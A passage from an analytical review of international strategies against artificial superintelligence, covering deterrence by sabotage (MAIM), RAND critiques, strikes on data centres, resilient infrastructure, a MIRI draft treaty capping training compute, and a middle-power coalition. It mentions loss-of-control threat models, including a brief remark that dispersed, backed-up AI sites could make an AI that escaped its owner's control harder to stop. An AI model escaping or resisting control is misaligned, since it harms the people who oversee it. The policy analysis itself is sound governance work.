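David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argues for a treaty instead, warns that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years. Over months, a government could escalate one step at a time and wait for a response after each, but if it had only days, it would have to begin with severe sabotage or set an earlier red line. Hendrycks and Khoja think inspections could make earlier red lines workable, but an earlier line would also forbid more harmless work.

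Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence does not need precise red lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without stating exactly how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. Courts also enforce vague standards, such as "reasonable" conduct. But Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threat to act against "AGI" would be too vague to influence anyone, and they want governments to clarify their intentions through continuing talks.

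The cyberattack example shows that a vague threat can work, although the conditions were favourable. Both the attacker and the victims know that shutting down a power grid is an attack. But a company that automates its research may think it is doing ordinary business. It could approach a vaguely defined limit without hostile intent, and its government might not find out until a rival had already responded.

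### Whether sabotage would stop a determined state

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary, argues that the threat of sabotage gives a state little incentive to abandon its ASI programme. A state that gives in loses its programme, while a state that defies the threat might win, and would lose its programme only if the sabotage were carried out.

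To put the objection in symbols, let *V* be the value of winning, *p* the probability that rivals' sabotage succeeds, and *C* the harm sabotage does to the target beyond ending its hope of winning, such as wasted money or casualties. If holding back is worth zero, racing is worth (1 − *p*)*V* − *pC* on average, so the threat of sabotage deters a state only if *pC* is greater than (1 − *p*)*V*. If *C* is close to zero, the state will race unless sabotage is almost certain to succeed. Even if sabotage works nine times in ten, *C* must be greater than a ninth of *V*, which is a great deal if the prize is world dominance.

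Mazarr adds that the threat may become weaker just when it matters most. A state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could use it to block an attack. Knowing this, rivals would have to act earlier, when the evidence was weaker. The leading state would have an incentive to hurry through the period when it was still vulnerable.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could be useful even against a state determined to race. Limited sabotage would show that its rivals were serious. Threats aimed specifically at intelligence recursion might persuade the state to choose safer methods, and protecting its project would take resources away from research. If it continued anyway, its rivals would have better evidence of its intentions and could consider stronger measures. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that a state expecting all this would make a bid for dominance.

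Their reply is strongest on the value of delay. Expensive protection and repeated disruption could slow a project considerably, which might allow time for negotiations. The reply is less convincing as an account of deterrence, because the "stronger measures" have to impose the extra cost *C*. Losing one data centre may not change a government's mind. Threatening wider harm would be more persuasive but would bring both countries closer to war.

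RAND's researchers and the defenders of MAIM also disagree about whether sabotage would work. According to Mazarr, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind a much smaller number of enormous data centres. The disagreement depends partly on the goal, since disrupting one training run might take a single successful operation, but preventing a large country from ever resuming would take far more. Wildeford and Delaney note that developers could rebuild, move their work elsewhere, spread it over many smaller sites or go underground. Saboteurs might therefore have to attack repeatedly, risking retaliation each time.

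That risk also makes the threat harder to believe. The 2018 review of American nuclear policy said that the United States might respond to a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and Wildeford and Delaney expect a missile strike on a data centre to be even more dangerous for the attacker. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

China's leaders might also doubt that ASI would let the United States dominate them. Delaney argues that a country can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that even exotic AI-powered attacks would probably leave dozens of warheads ready for retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney add that China might steal the leading model. If nuclear deterrence would survive ASI, China's threat to start a conflict over American AI is less credible, but China also has less need to make it.

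### The temptation to strike first

Under MAIM, each side always has a reason to consider attacking the other. Arnold describes how this could escalate. A government that expects its rival to attack its AI project once the project looks advanced enough may attack first. The rival can foresee this, and so has a reason to move even earlier. Rehman and colleagues feared that both sides would study each other's AI with near-paranoid intensity, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

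Instead of attacking, a state could move first by deploying its own AGI. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* warns that a state could launch an unfinished and unsafe system to stop its rival from deploying one first. Both governments might understand that the technology could destroy them and still fear the other's success more. A threat of sabotage could make this worse, because every extra month of safety testing would also give saboteurs another month to act.

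Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the pursuit of world dominance is unilateral and coercive, and that sabotaging it is self-defence. Wildeford and Delaney point out that most people today regard training an AI as legitimate and bombing a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that to change as officials understand ASI better, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

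They also argue that the temptation will exist with or without MAIM. Intelligence agencies already spy on foreign AI projects, and military cyber units have a standing duty to prepare attacks. Without agreed rules, governments might escalate too early or by mistake. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even prefer war if it lost hope of sabotaging the leading projects or stealing their models. Under MAIM, governments would have a less drastic option to try before war.

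Whether deterrence by threatened sabotage would make countries safer depends on what their governments already believe. If Washington and Beijing both expect superintelligence to decide their future, and both are secretly preparing to attack, then talks about limits and an escalation ladder that starts with mild steps could make them safer. Mazarr sees little sign of such beliefs. He reports that Chinese experts mostly see the contest with the United States as gradual, and think the practical use of AI matters as much as having the most capable models. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment gives one country absolute superiority. If he is right, a public doctrine of sabotage could lead governments to fear such a moment even though it might never come.

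Mazarr's reassurance also depends on a forecast. If automated research suddenly accelerated, a gradual contest could turn into the kind that Hendrycks and Khoja fear, and governments would have little time to agree on rules. They could discuss misunderstandings and emergency communication now without declaring that they intend to attack each other's laboratories.

### Who would attack, and why

Burdette and Demelash, at RAND, drew on research on preventive war to develop a framework of variables that influence the pressure to attack, and applied it to three scenarios involving AGI. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

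If Burdette and Demelash are right, the leading state may be a greater danger than the lagging state usually pictured as the attacker under MAIM. A state that had just built AGI might see a brief opportunity to stop everyone else, perhaps with better weapons and intelligence than before. A lagging state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to attack a strong rival without those advantages. It would also have to act on a prediction of what AGI could do, while the leader would already know.

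One reason for caution about this finding is that the United States, the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its monopoly. A state with a monopoly on AGI might be more tempted to attack if it expected to disarm its rivals with little bloodshed, but a leader who doubted that would face much the same objections to war as American leaders did then.

The debate over MAIM suggests that a government would be most likely to attack if its leaders believed that AGI gives its first owner a lasting advantage, that a rival will soon have it, that an attack would succeed, and that the retaliation would be bearable. A government might easily hold one or two of these beliefs, but it will seldom hold all four with enough confidence to risk a nuclear war. This fits Burdette and Demelash's finding that the overall probability of an attack is low.

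Exercises suggest that belief in a lasting advantage is especially important. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that participants in a RAND exercise who thought AGI would give its first owner such an advantage wanted a more aggressive American response. That response would have required bypassing the government's usual decision procedures, which slow officials down but also give people who doubt the evidence a chance to object.

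Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reported that in a board game about the AI race, teams representing governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to prevent the leader from deploying transformative AI. The game's developers said this concern had risen over time. In these cases the weaker side attacked, which points in a different direction from the RAND analysis. The game is poor evidence of how often real governments would attack, because players risk nothing and know from the start that AI will be decisive. It does show that people think of attacking the leader without anyone teaching them a doctrine.

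### Data centres as military targets

Strikes on data centres are now part of American policy debate. Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, wrote *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) for the Center for a New American Security, a research organisation in Washington. He recommends that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. If China made a surprise breakthrough, he writes, the United States should consider extreme measures, including military strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system. The strikes might be preventive, carried out before China had AGI. Officials would have to work out which facilities to attack and with which weapons, and consider the risk of a general war.

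Stokes wants officials to find out what intelligence they would need to justify an attack, but he does not recommend one. A well-designed exercise might convince them that they could never obtain that intelligence. Under MAIM, Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine every leading power restrained by the same threat, whereas Stokes wants the United States to be ready to stop China while continuing its own development. That would encourage Beijing to prepare the same kind of attack on the United States, and give it no reason to accept limits.

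Parts of Stokes's own report also weaken the case for strikes. He argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to apply it to valuable tasks at a reasonable cost, and might sometimes fail. He adds that AGI may not arrive at a distinct or observable moment, and that China's AI community does not focus on it as Silicon Valley's does. An American president could therefore start a war to prevent an advantage that China was not close to gaining, or could not have used. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called strikes based on possible future uses of data centres "the height of recklessness".

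Stokes also proposes preparing to steal or reverse-engineer Chinese AGI if China builds it first. This would be less likely to start a war than bombing, and the United States could wait to act until the technology existed. Theft might restore the balance of power, but it would not help contain the AI, because a second government would then have a dangerous system.

In March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, Iran struck Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. The attacks show that a government at war may treat commercial data centres as military targets, even when they belong to a foreign company and are in a third country. Governments and companies planning large data centres now have to consider missile and drone attacks as well as hacking.

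The attacks are much weaker evidence about a confrontation between nuclear powers. They caused no nuclear crisis, but that is no reason to expect that an American attack on China would cause none. Iran has no nuclear weapons, and neither do the two countries it hit. The United States does, but the data centres were outside its territory and it was already in conflict with Iran, so the strikes did not start the fighting. An American strike on mainland China would hit the territory of a nuclear-armed state, possibly without any earlier fighting. Chinese leaders would have to decide whether it was a limited attack on AI or the start of an attempt to disable their military, and some of the same networks and power supplies might serve both AI and the military.

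The Gulf attacks also do not show whether bombing can hold back a determined AI programme, because interrupting a company's services is far easier than preventing a large country from training a model elsewhere. Judging that would require knowing at least how quickly the owner moved its work and whether it responded by hiding and protecting its remaining computers.

### Riding out the race

Some RAND researchers draw the opposite lesson from the danger of sabotage and want to make AI projects harder to disrupt. Frelinger and Mueller's version, "AGI Rideout", is inspired by developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A rival has little reason to launch a surprise attack that will not achieve much. The United States would therefore make its AI industry more resilient and develop counters to an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons, hoping to prevent a war that neither side could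 expect to win quickly. It would not try to slow the adversary's AI.

The anonymous *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), a critical review of the strategy, describes its plan to protect and disperse AI infrastructure, with backups for what an attack might destroy. A new agency would organise responses to emerging threats, and a national intelligence centre would monitor adversaries' AI. Frelinger and Mueller apparently reject MAIM because preventive attacks on AI infrastructure could cause a catastrophe and governments cannot reliably tell when a rival is approaching AGI. According to the review, their own intelligence centre would face a similar problem, since it would have to recognise dangerous uses of AI early enough to develop countermeasures. That may still be easier, because a new weapon eventually has to leave the laboratory. A mistaken warning would also lead to unnecessary defensive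 spending rather than an unnecessary attack.

Mazarr's alternative, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", adds diplomacy. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects and offer enough transparency to make the promises more believable. The United States would also keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind, and improve its intelligence on foreign progress. Mazarr wants to hide, disperse and defend AI facilities so that nobody can expect to disable them in a single attack. He also wants society to be able to withstand and recover from attacks on its infrastructure.

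This is nearly the reverse of what MAIM requires. Hendrycks and Khoja want AI projects to remain visible and vulnerable, because they see heavy protection as a sign that a project's owner intends to dominate. Mazarr wants projects protected because vulnerable ones invite attack. Both fear that a rival will misread the situation. The anonymous review raises the first concern, warning that China might interpret American efforts to protect data centres as preparation for a breakout. A public promise of restraint might help, but it will not do much to reassure a government that already suspects deception.

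Resilience is the better strategy when progress is gradual, because a country that survives the first shock can copy a rival's advances, develop defences and repair what it has lost. If AI rapidly improves itself, those adjustments may come too late, and protecting data centres would not prevent a rival from becoming far more powerful. The review considers this the central weakness of AGI Rideout and also questions whether such a broad programme would be as cheap as Frelinger and Mueller suggest. But most of the preparations would still be useful if AGI arrived slowly or never, whereas a preventive strike on a project that would have failed anyway would only cause damage and risk retaliation.

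However, the strategy leaves a large gap in the containment of dangerous AI, because a state that is deterred from attacking others can still lose control of its own system. Rideout also proposes that governments spread AI across protected sites and build backups that can survive an enemy's attempt to shut them down. These precautions could make the AI running there harder to stop if it escaped its owner's control.

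## A treaty led by the United States and China that halts large-scale training

A treaty that halted the training of more capable models everywhere might also keep countries from losing control of their own AI. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an early draft of one. States would ban AI systems that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop and regulate those above 10²¹ FLOP. They would review the ban's limit every year, because Miotti expected that it would need to be lowered as algorithms improved. He left the creation of an enforcement agency to later negotiations. Governments would report suspected dangerous projects to the United Nations Security Council and settle their disputes peacefully, and no clause authorised the use of force.

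Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), filled in much of what Miotti had left open. Their draft agreement of November 2025 has fifteen articles with a commentary on each. They published a shorter conference version in July 2026. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join, and the halt would last until researchers knew how to build ASI safely, possibly for decades. The two countries would form an Executive Council, which could later admit others. A technical body under the council would track chips, review training runs and update the detailed rules.

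The proposal acknowledges that neither government was worried enough to sign the treaty when the draft was written, so it sketches a gradual route. The two governments would first issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure communication channels and give advance notice of large training runs, and only after that agree to binding limits.

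### The limits on training, chips and research

The draft bans any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must first give the technical body access to its code and data. The run may begin only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site have approved it in writing, and it may use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body can pause a run if the model shows worrying abilities. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission. The technical body can exempt particular activities, such as work on medical technology or self-driving vehicles, unless a council member objects.

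Existing models would remain legal to use, including those bigger than any that could lawfully be trained under the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement cites an estimate that about 30 had taken more than 10²⁵. Because anyone can download many of these models, the agreement would not recall them. It would limit further training of an existing model to 10²³ FLOP, which should prevent large modifications.

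The proposal sets the ban below the frontier to leave a margin for improvements in algorithms before any treaty takes effect. But a limit chosen for the algorithms of 2025 might already be too high by the time governments sign.

The draft also requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to operate only in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Each country has 120 days to find its clusters, register them and move them if necessary. Owners keep their chips and can use them remotely. If inspectors cannot tell whether the chips in a facility are doing forbidden work, the operator has to switch them off. The technical body tracks new chips from the factory to their final facility.

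Article VIII restricts research that would bring the world closer to ASI or make violations harder to detect. This includes work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. Some of this research could continue under monitoring. The rest would be illegal, and nobody in a member country could fund, teach or publish it. Specialised work, for example on medical diagnosis or climate models, would remain unrestricted.

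In a talk about an earlier version, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Scher called the research ban one of the plan's weak points, because one country can hardly be sure that another's scientists are not working in secret. He was more hopeful about banning research by humans, since the leading AI companies employ only a few thousand researchers. If AI systems did most of the research, inspectors would have to find out what people were asking finished models to do, which he considered much harder. The draft's optimism on this point is based on the models of August 2025, which did not obviously seem able to advance AI research very far by themselves.

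### How better algorithms shrink the cluster that inspectors must watch

The limit of 16 H100s is based on a calculation of how long a training run would take. The time is *T* = *C* / (*N* × *p* × *u*), where *C* is the total number of operations, *N* the number of chips, *p* the top speed of each chip, and *u* the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format in which an H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a utilisation of 50%, which they consider realistic but optimistic. Sixteen chips then perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, reaching 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. In the more common 16-bit format, which is half as fast, the chips would take four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

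A small group with unmonitored chips could therefore easily break the reporting rule, but would need a very long time to break the ban. This stops being true if algorithms keep improving. The table shows what happens to a capability that initially takes 10²⁴ FLOP if algorithms improve threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use.

| Years of progress | FLOP needed for the same capability | Time on 16 H100s | Number of H100s that would need two years |
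|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 2 years | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days | 0.2 |

If inspectors can safely ignore clusters of up to 16 H100s at the start, that limit falls to fewer than two H100s after two years and to a fifth of an H100 after four. MIRI says an H100 has only three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware, so by then inspectors would have to worry about single home computers. A few months later, reaching the capability would take less than 10²² FLOP, and the developer would not have to report the training run.

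This arithmetic ignores memory, data and skill, all of which would slow a small group. But progress could also be faster. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer architecture used in today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2. In December 2025, MIRI's technical governance team published an analysis suggesting that the computation needed to catch up with an existing capability might fall 60-fold each year. After one year at that rate, 16 H100s could reproduce the forbidden capability in 12 days.

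The hardware rules therefore depend on the research ban, the part of the treaty that inspectors would find hardest to check. If some banned research continued, the coalition could respond by lowering the limits. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could do this immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either the United States or China could block approval. The proposal presents the need for consensus as an advantage because it also prevents either country from loosening the limits under short-term pressure.

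### From a suspicion to an inspection

Suppose American satellites detect unexplained heat from a warehouse in a member country that has no seat on the council. Under Article XI, the United States would notify that country and inform the council. The country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain the heat. If the explanation were unconvincing, the United States could ask for a challenge inspection under Article X.

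Once the council called for an inspection, the country would have to open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, foreign officials could watch the building and inspect people and vehicles leaving it. Both the accuser and the accused would have to approve the inspection team. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year, unless the council changed the number. If the council concluded that the country had broken the agreement, it could impose closer monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend the forceful measures in Article XII.

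These deadlines are short for diplomacy. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which served as a model for the draft, gives states up to ten days to clarify a suspicion. Scher and colleagues hope their procedure is fast enough that governments will wait for a ruling before using force, but the draft sets no deadline for the council's decision. Even if the council decided at once, six days could pass between the first message and the opening of the warehouse. That is slightly longer than 2,000 hidden H100s would need to pass 10²⁴ FLOP on the assumptions above. The inspectors might find idle chips and no sign of the model because someone had already copied it elsewhere.

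The low limit makes such a delay less dangerous. The authors expect a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to be harmless, at least with 2025 algorithms, and the same 2,000 chips would need more than a year and a half to reach 10²⁶. The procedure would probably be quick enough to interrupt a long run on a small hidden cluster, if someone noticed the cluster. Twenty inspections a year may also be too few for a large country, whose government could scatter its chips across many small sites.

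### Whether the United States and China could block inspections of themselves

Article X requires the Executive Council to approve each challenge inspection by consensus. As long as the United States and China are the only members, either can block an inspection of its own territory or of a friendly country. The procedure is therefore weakest for the two countries that lead AI development and have the most reason to suspect each other.

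The team's earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, did not have this problem. Its council consists of the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected countries. A majority can approve an inspection, so a suspected country can be outvoted. Inspections are even harder to stop under the Chemical Weapons Convention, where they go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes against them.

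Scher and colleagues defend the smaller council on the grounds that it reflects who holds power in AI and keeps decisions quick. They may well be right that the two governments would sign nothing else, since neither is likely to let a majority of other countries decide who may enter its military sites. But this arrangement also makes the treaty easier to break.

Even with the veto, both governments would have inspectors at declared facilities and run their own verification programmes, using satellites and other intelligence. The technical body would also have to give them everything it learned. The veto matters at undeclared sites, where a secret project would be. A refusal to open one would look suspicious, but an innocent government might also refuse to protect a weapons laboratory. Without the evidence from an inspection, the other side would then have to decide whether to tolerate the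 refusal, leave the agreement or use force.

A modest change to the AI agreement could close most of this gap by giving the United States and China each a fixed number of inspections that the other may not refuse, and leaving the council to vote on any more. The nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow similarly gave each side a yearly quota of inspections in the other's territory. Military laboratories would need special rules, such as letting inspectors measure power use without seeing what is on the screens. Each government would lose some secrecy but gain a way to settle suspicions without a confrontation.

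### What Article XII permits

Article XII lets any member take "Protective Actions" on its own if it has credible evidence that someone is trying, or is about to try, to build ASI in violation of the agreement. These include cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chip clusters, and military action to disable or destroy AI hardware. The target may be a member, a country outside the agreement, or a private group.

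The article also requires actions to be necessary and proportionate, and governments should use them only as a last resort. Except in emergencies and time-sensitive situations, governments must first try other measures, such as trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. They must reduce harm to civilians and essential services wherever practical. They may not use an action as a pretext for taking territory or resources, changing a regime or pursuing wider military aims, or permanently occupy or annex land.

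The acting government must publish a statement as soon as security permits, explaining the action's purpose, identifying its targets, setting out the conditions for stopping, and promising to stop once they are met. The action must end when the coalition certifies that the forbidden activity has ceased, when the target verifiably surrenders or destroys the hardware, or when the acting government decides that the threat is over. Other members promise not to retaliate against a measured action or treat it as aggression. The Executive Council reviews every action and can respond if it was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted.

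Several of these limits have wide exceptions. The stated reason for early force is the speed at which ASI could become a threat, so an attacker could describe almost any case as time-sensitive and skip the milder measures. The protection of civilians is "subject to mission requirements". A government could occupy territory temporarily. Because the council decides by consensus, either the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

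The definitions in Article II widen the permission further. Anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation counts as trying to build ASI, even though the treaty defines ASI as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A company that secretly used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a translation model would meet this condition, although a strike on it would hardly be proportionate. Under MAIM, governments would have to argue about whether a rival had crossed a vague line. The treaty's numerical limit should prevent some misunderstandings. But the limit is set low to leave time to respond, so it also allows governments to consider force long before a model is dangerous.

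The legal basis is also doubtful. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack, and any harm might be years away. Members could agree to accept Protective Actions, but countries outside the agreement would not have consented to them.

MIRI defends the article by arguing that states will act against a threat to their survival whatever a treaty permits. Saying so openly should deter violations, and it allows the treaty to set conditions on such action. MIRI presents the agreement as a way to avoid war, because it gives frightened governments something else to try first. The agreement improves on MAIM in this respect. Both leading powers would have stopped their own large training runs, so neither would be attacking to protect its lead, and a government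 under suspicion could invite inspectors in.

This is most persuasive when the violator is weak. The paper's examples of forceful action, such as the 1998 bombing of Iraq, involve countries without nuclear weapons. If the United States struck a Chinese data centre, or China an American one, peace would depend on the victim keeping a promise not to retaliate, even in the immediate aftermath of the attack. Either country could also have vetoed an inspection in that dispute.

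### Whether the treaty would enable tyranny

*Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia* (2025), a blog post about an earlier paper by members of the same team, called their plans an "unsettlingly authoritarian roadmap". It objected to chip tracking, centralised data centres and hardware off switches, arguing that such powers invite corruption and abuse and could destroy the freedoms they are supposed to protect.

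The draft agreement includes much of this and adds controls on people. Officials would interview AI researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. In a reply to objections about countries outside the agreement, MIRI wrote that people who move abroad to continue forbidden research need to know that they risk arrest. Scher and colleagues suggest that states might consider classifying deliberate attempts to build ASI as a crime against humanity.

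They respond to the charge of authoritarianism by arguing that ASI would concentrate power far more than the treaty would. If a private company built an ASI that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world, and little could stop them from making their rule permanent. They add that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. To limit abuse, they propose defining the new powers narrowly, sharing control among several countries and making the system transparent.

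The comparison holds only if someone would otherwise build ASI fairly soon and manage to control it. If ASI is still far away, the treaty would create dangerous powers to prevent a dictatorship that nobody was about to establish. The paper expresses doubt that anyone could control an ASI built with current methods. In that case, the main argument for the treaty is that it prevents extinction, which may well justify some risk of tyranny but does not reduce that risk.

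Much of that risk comes from who would govern the system. Amendments take effect as soon as the Executive Council agrees on them, so the United States and China could change the treaty without a vote by the other members. In the team's earlier version, every member generally had to accept an amendment. A country that disliked an amendment could leave after a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It would still face Protective Actions if it later tried to build ASI.

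Rivalry between the United States and China would provide some protection against policies that served only one of them, since the other could veto them, but not against policies that suited both, such as keeping other countries dependent on American and Chinese AI services. Over several decades, the two governments might also come to value their power under the treaty for itself and be slow to lift restrictions that were no longer necessary. Other members could reduce the danger by insisting on a vote on amendments and on a rule that the restrictions end on a fixed date unless a large majority renews them. These terms would give the two leaders less control, and the fixed date would give a patient violator time to prepare for the end of the restrictions.

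For most people, the treaty would be less intrusive than the blog post suggests. Very few individuals own more than 16 H100s, and the treaty is meant to leave home computers alone. But this depends on the research ban. If the ban failed, the coalition would eventually have to choose between mass surveillance and a treaty that no longer worked.

### Countries that refuse to join

A partial halt could make the race more dangerous, because cautious countries would stop while reckless ones continued. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A joint American and Chinese pause without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. MIRI adds that countries outside the agreement could attract researchers and host secret projects for members. They could also improve algorithms until they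 no longer needed many chips.

To encourage such countries to join, the coalition would let members use its computing clusters for approved purposes, and richer members would help poorer ones with the costs. Only members could own large numbers of AI chips. A country that stayed out would lose access to new AI chips and to the machines that make them, and members might ban imports of its AI services. Under the draft, members would also need the technical body's permission to sell outsiders any chips made with 28-nanometre or more advanced technology. These include the processors in modern phones and computers, which few economies could do without.

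The supply chain makes this threat credible. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all leading AI processors. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could promise to follow the rules without formally joining, as it does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If China and the main chip-making countries took part, outsiders would find it extremely hard to replace chips that wore out or became obsolete.

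But the nuclear precedent is not very reassuring. MIRI cites North Korea and Iran to show how the world can punish states that pursue forbidden technology, yet North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, endured the sanctions and built nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired them without joining the treaty. The treaty still gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear powers low, but MIRI thinks that even one ASI could be fatal. Controls on chips may work better than controls on nuclear material, because so few companies make the essential equipment. If the chip controls failed, the coalition would have to fall back on Article XII, possibly against a country with nuclear weapons.

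MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the Soviet Union's with Britain and the United States against Germany. It argues that ASI will attract some governments and companies so strongly that threats cannot deter them, and that the coalition therefore has to make building it impossible.

The comparison with wartime alliances helps explain why Washington and Beijing might cooperate despite their mistrust. But such alliances last only as long as the threat, as MIRI acknowledges. Their members could also see the enemy, whereas there would be no ASI to see if the halt succeeded. After ten uneventful years, new leaders might still be paying for inspections, forgoing better AI and threatening distant countries because of a danger they knew only from other people's arguments.

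### Why the agreement leaves the chips in existence

Scher and colleagues decided against destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, although this would greatly lengthen the time a violator needs to develop prohibited AI. People need chips to run existing AI models, which are useful. Letting countries keep chips under supervision also gives them a reason to join, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers civilian nuclear technology to states that give up nuclear weapons. They think inspectors can verify how countries use their chips, so they doubt that the extra time is worth losing these benefits.

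This choice leaves other countries very little time to respond if a major power openly breaks the agreement. On the earlier assumptions, a government that expelled the inspectors from a facility with 100,000 H100s could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about three hours and 10²⁶ in 12 days. Nobody knows how much computation ASI would take, and the government would still need skilled engineers and good algorithms. But the usual sequence of questions, inspections and sanctions could hardly be completed in that time. Other countries would have to decide almost at once whether the breach was an emergency for which Article XII permits immediate force.

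The draft offers some protection. The council can limit how many chips the world makes each year, to keep growing stocks from shortening the window further. Concentrating chips in a few known facilities makes them easier to disable. Article VII also allows for chips that the council could switch off remotely, but because the council acts by consensus, the United States and China could each block the shutdown of their own chips.

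The treaty leaves out some stronger safeguards that the paper mentions. The two countries could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters, or place important clusters in third countries that could confiscate them. Chips could also be made to stop working unless several governments regularly renewed their licences. Expiring licences look like the best addition to this treaty, because they would let each country stop the other's training without bombing, and a refused licence, unlike a destroyed cluster, can be restored after a false alarm. But either government could also misuse its power to refuse renewal, for instance in a quarrel over trade or Taiwan.

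## A coalition of middle powers that presses the superpowers to stop

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted can't begin until the United States and China both want it. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025), by the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, starts instead with "middle powers", countries that have little chance of building ASI first. They would form a coalition to deter everyone, including both superpowers, from building it. The coalition could adopt verification rules that already exist in draft, such as those in MIRI's treaty, and would add a way to press reluctant countries into accepting them.

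### The Vassal's Wager

A companion paper, AI Scenarios' *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), makes the case for joining the coalition. It assumes that AI systems will eventually do most AI research, so the country with the best AI would improve its AI fastest and keep extending its lead. Without an international agreement, the superpowers would then race, risking defeat, war and loss of control, much the same "triple risk" that Rendall and colleagues describe.

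A middle power that does nothing to stop the race can only ally with one superpower and hope that it wins. The paper calls this the "Vassal's Wager". For this to succeed, the superpower must build ASI before its rival, keep control of it and avoid a devastating war. Even then, the middle power would have no recourse if the superpower stopped respecting its sovereignty.

Other writers see more merit in allying with a superpower. Chatham House, a British research institute, describes a strategy in which a country commits fully to one superpower's AI ecosystem in return for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. Forethought, a research organisation, recommends that middle powers bargain harder. They would help the United States against China while it needs their help, and build up factories and other physical industries that complement AI. They would use this leverage to ensure that a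 future superintelligence refuses to crush them.

A middle power's best choice depends on how far AI progresses. If progress levels off, a superpower's ally gets useful technology, while a coalition member may have given up trade to prevent something that was never going to happen. If progress is fast, Forethought's bargain has to hold even once the superpower no longer needs its allies. Training the AI to respect the allies might achieve this, but only if the allies could check what its developers had trained it to do. The coalition is also risky, because it fails unless both superpowers give in.

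### From trade controls to self-defence

Members would first control exports of AI-related hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and restrict imports of AI services from them. The proposal cites the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents.

Penalties would then rise with the danger of the research a country pursued outside the verification rules, from stricter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. The agreement would define each red line and its countermeasure in advance.

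All members would escalate together. Outsiders would know what to expect if they crossed a line, and the coalition hopes any retaliation would fall on all its members rather than on one. MAIM also relies on an escalation ladder, but its lower steps are covert, whereas the coalition would begin with public, easily reversible penalties.

The agreement would declare the most dangerous AI research an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack. In extreme cases, a member could then claim a right of self-defence and use force before anyone had completed an ASI.

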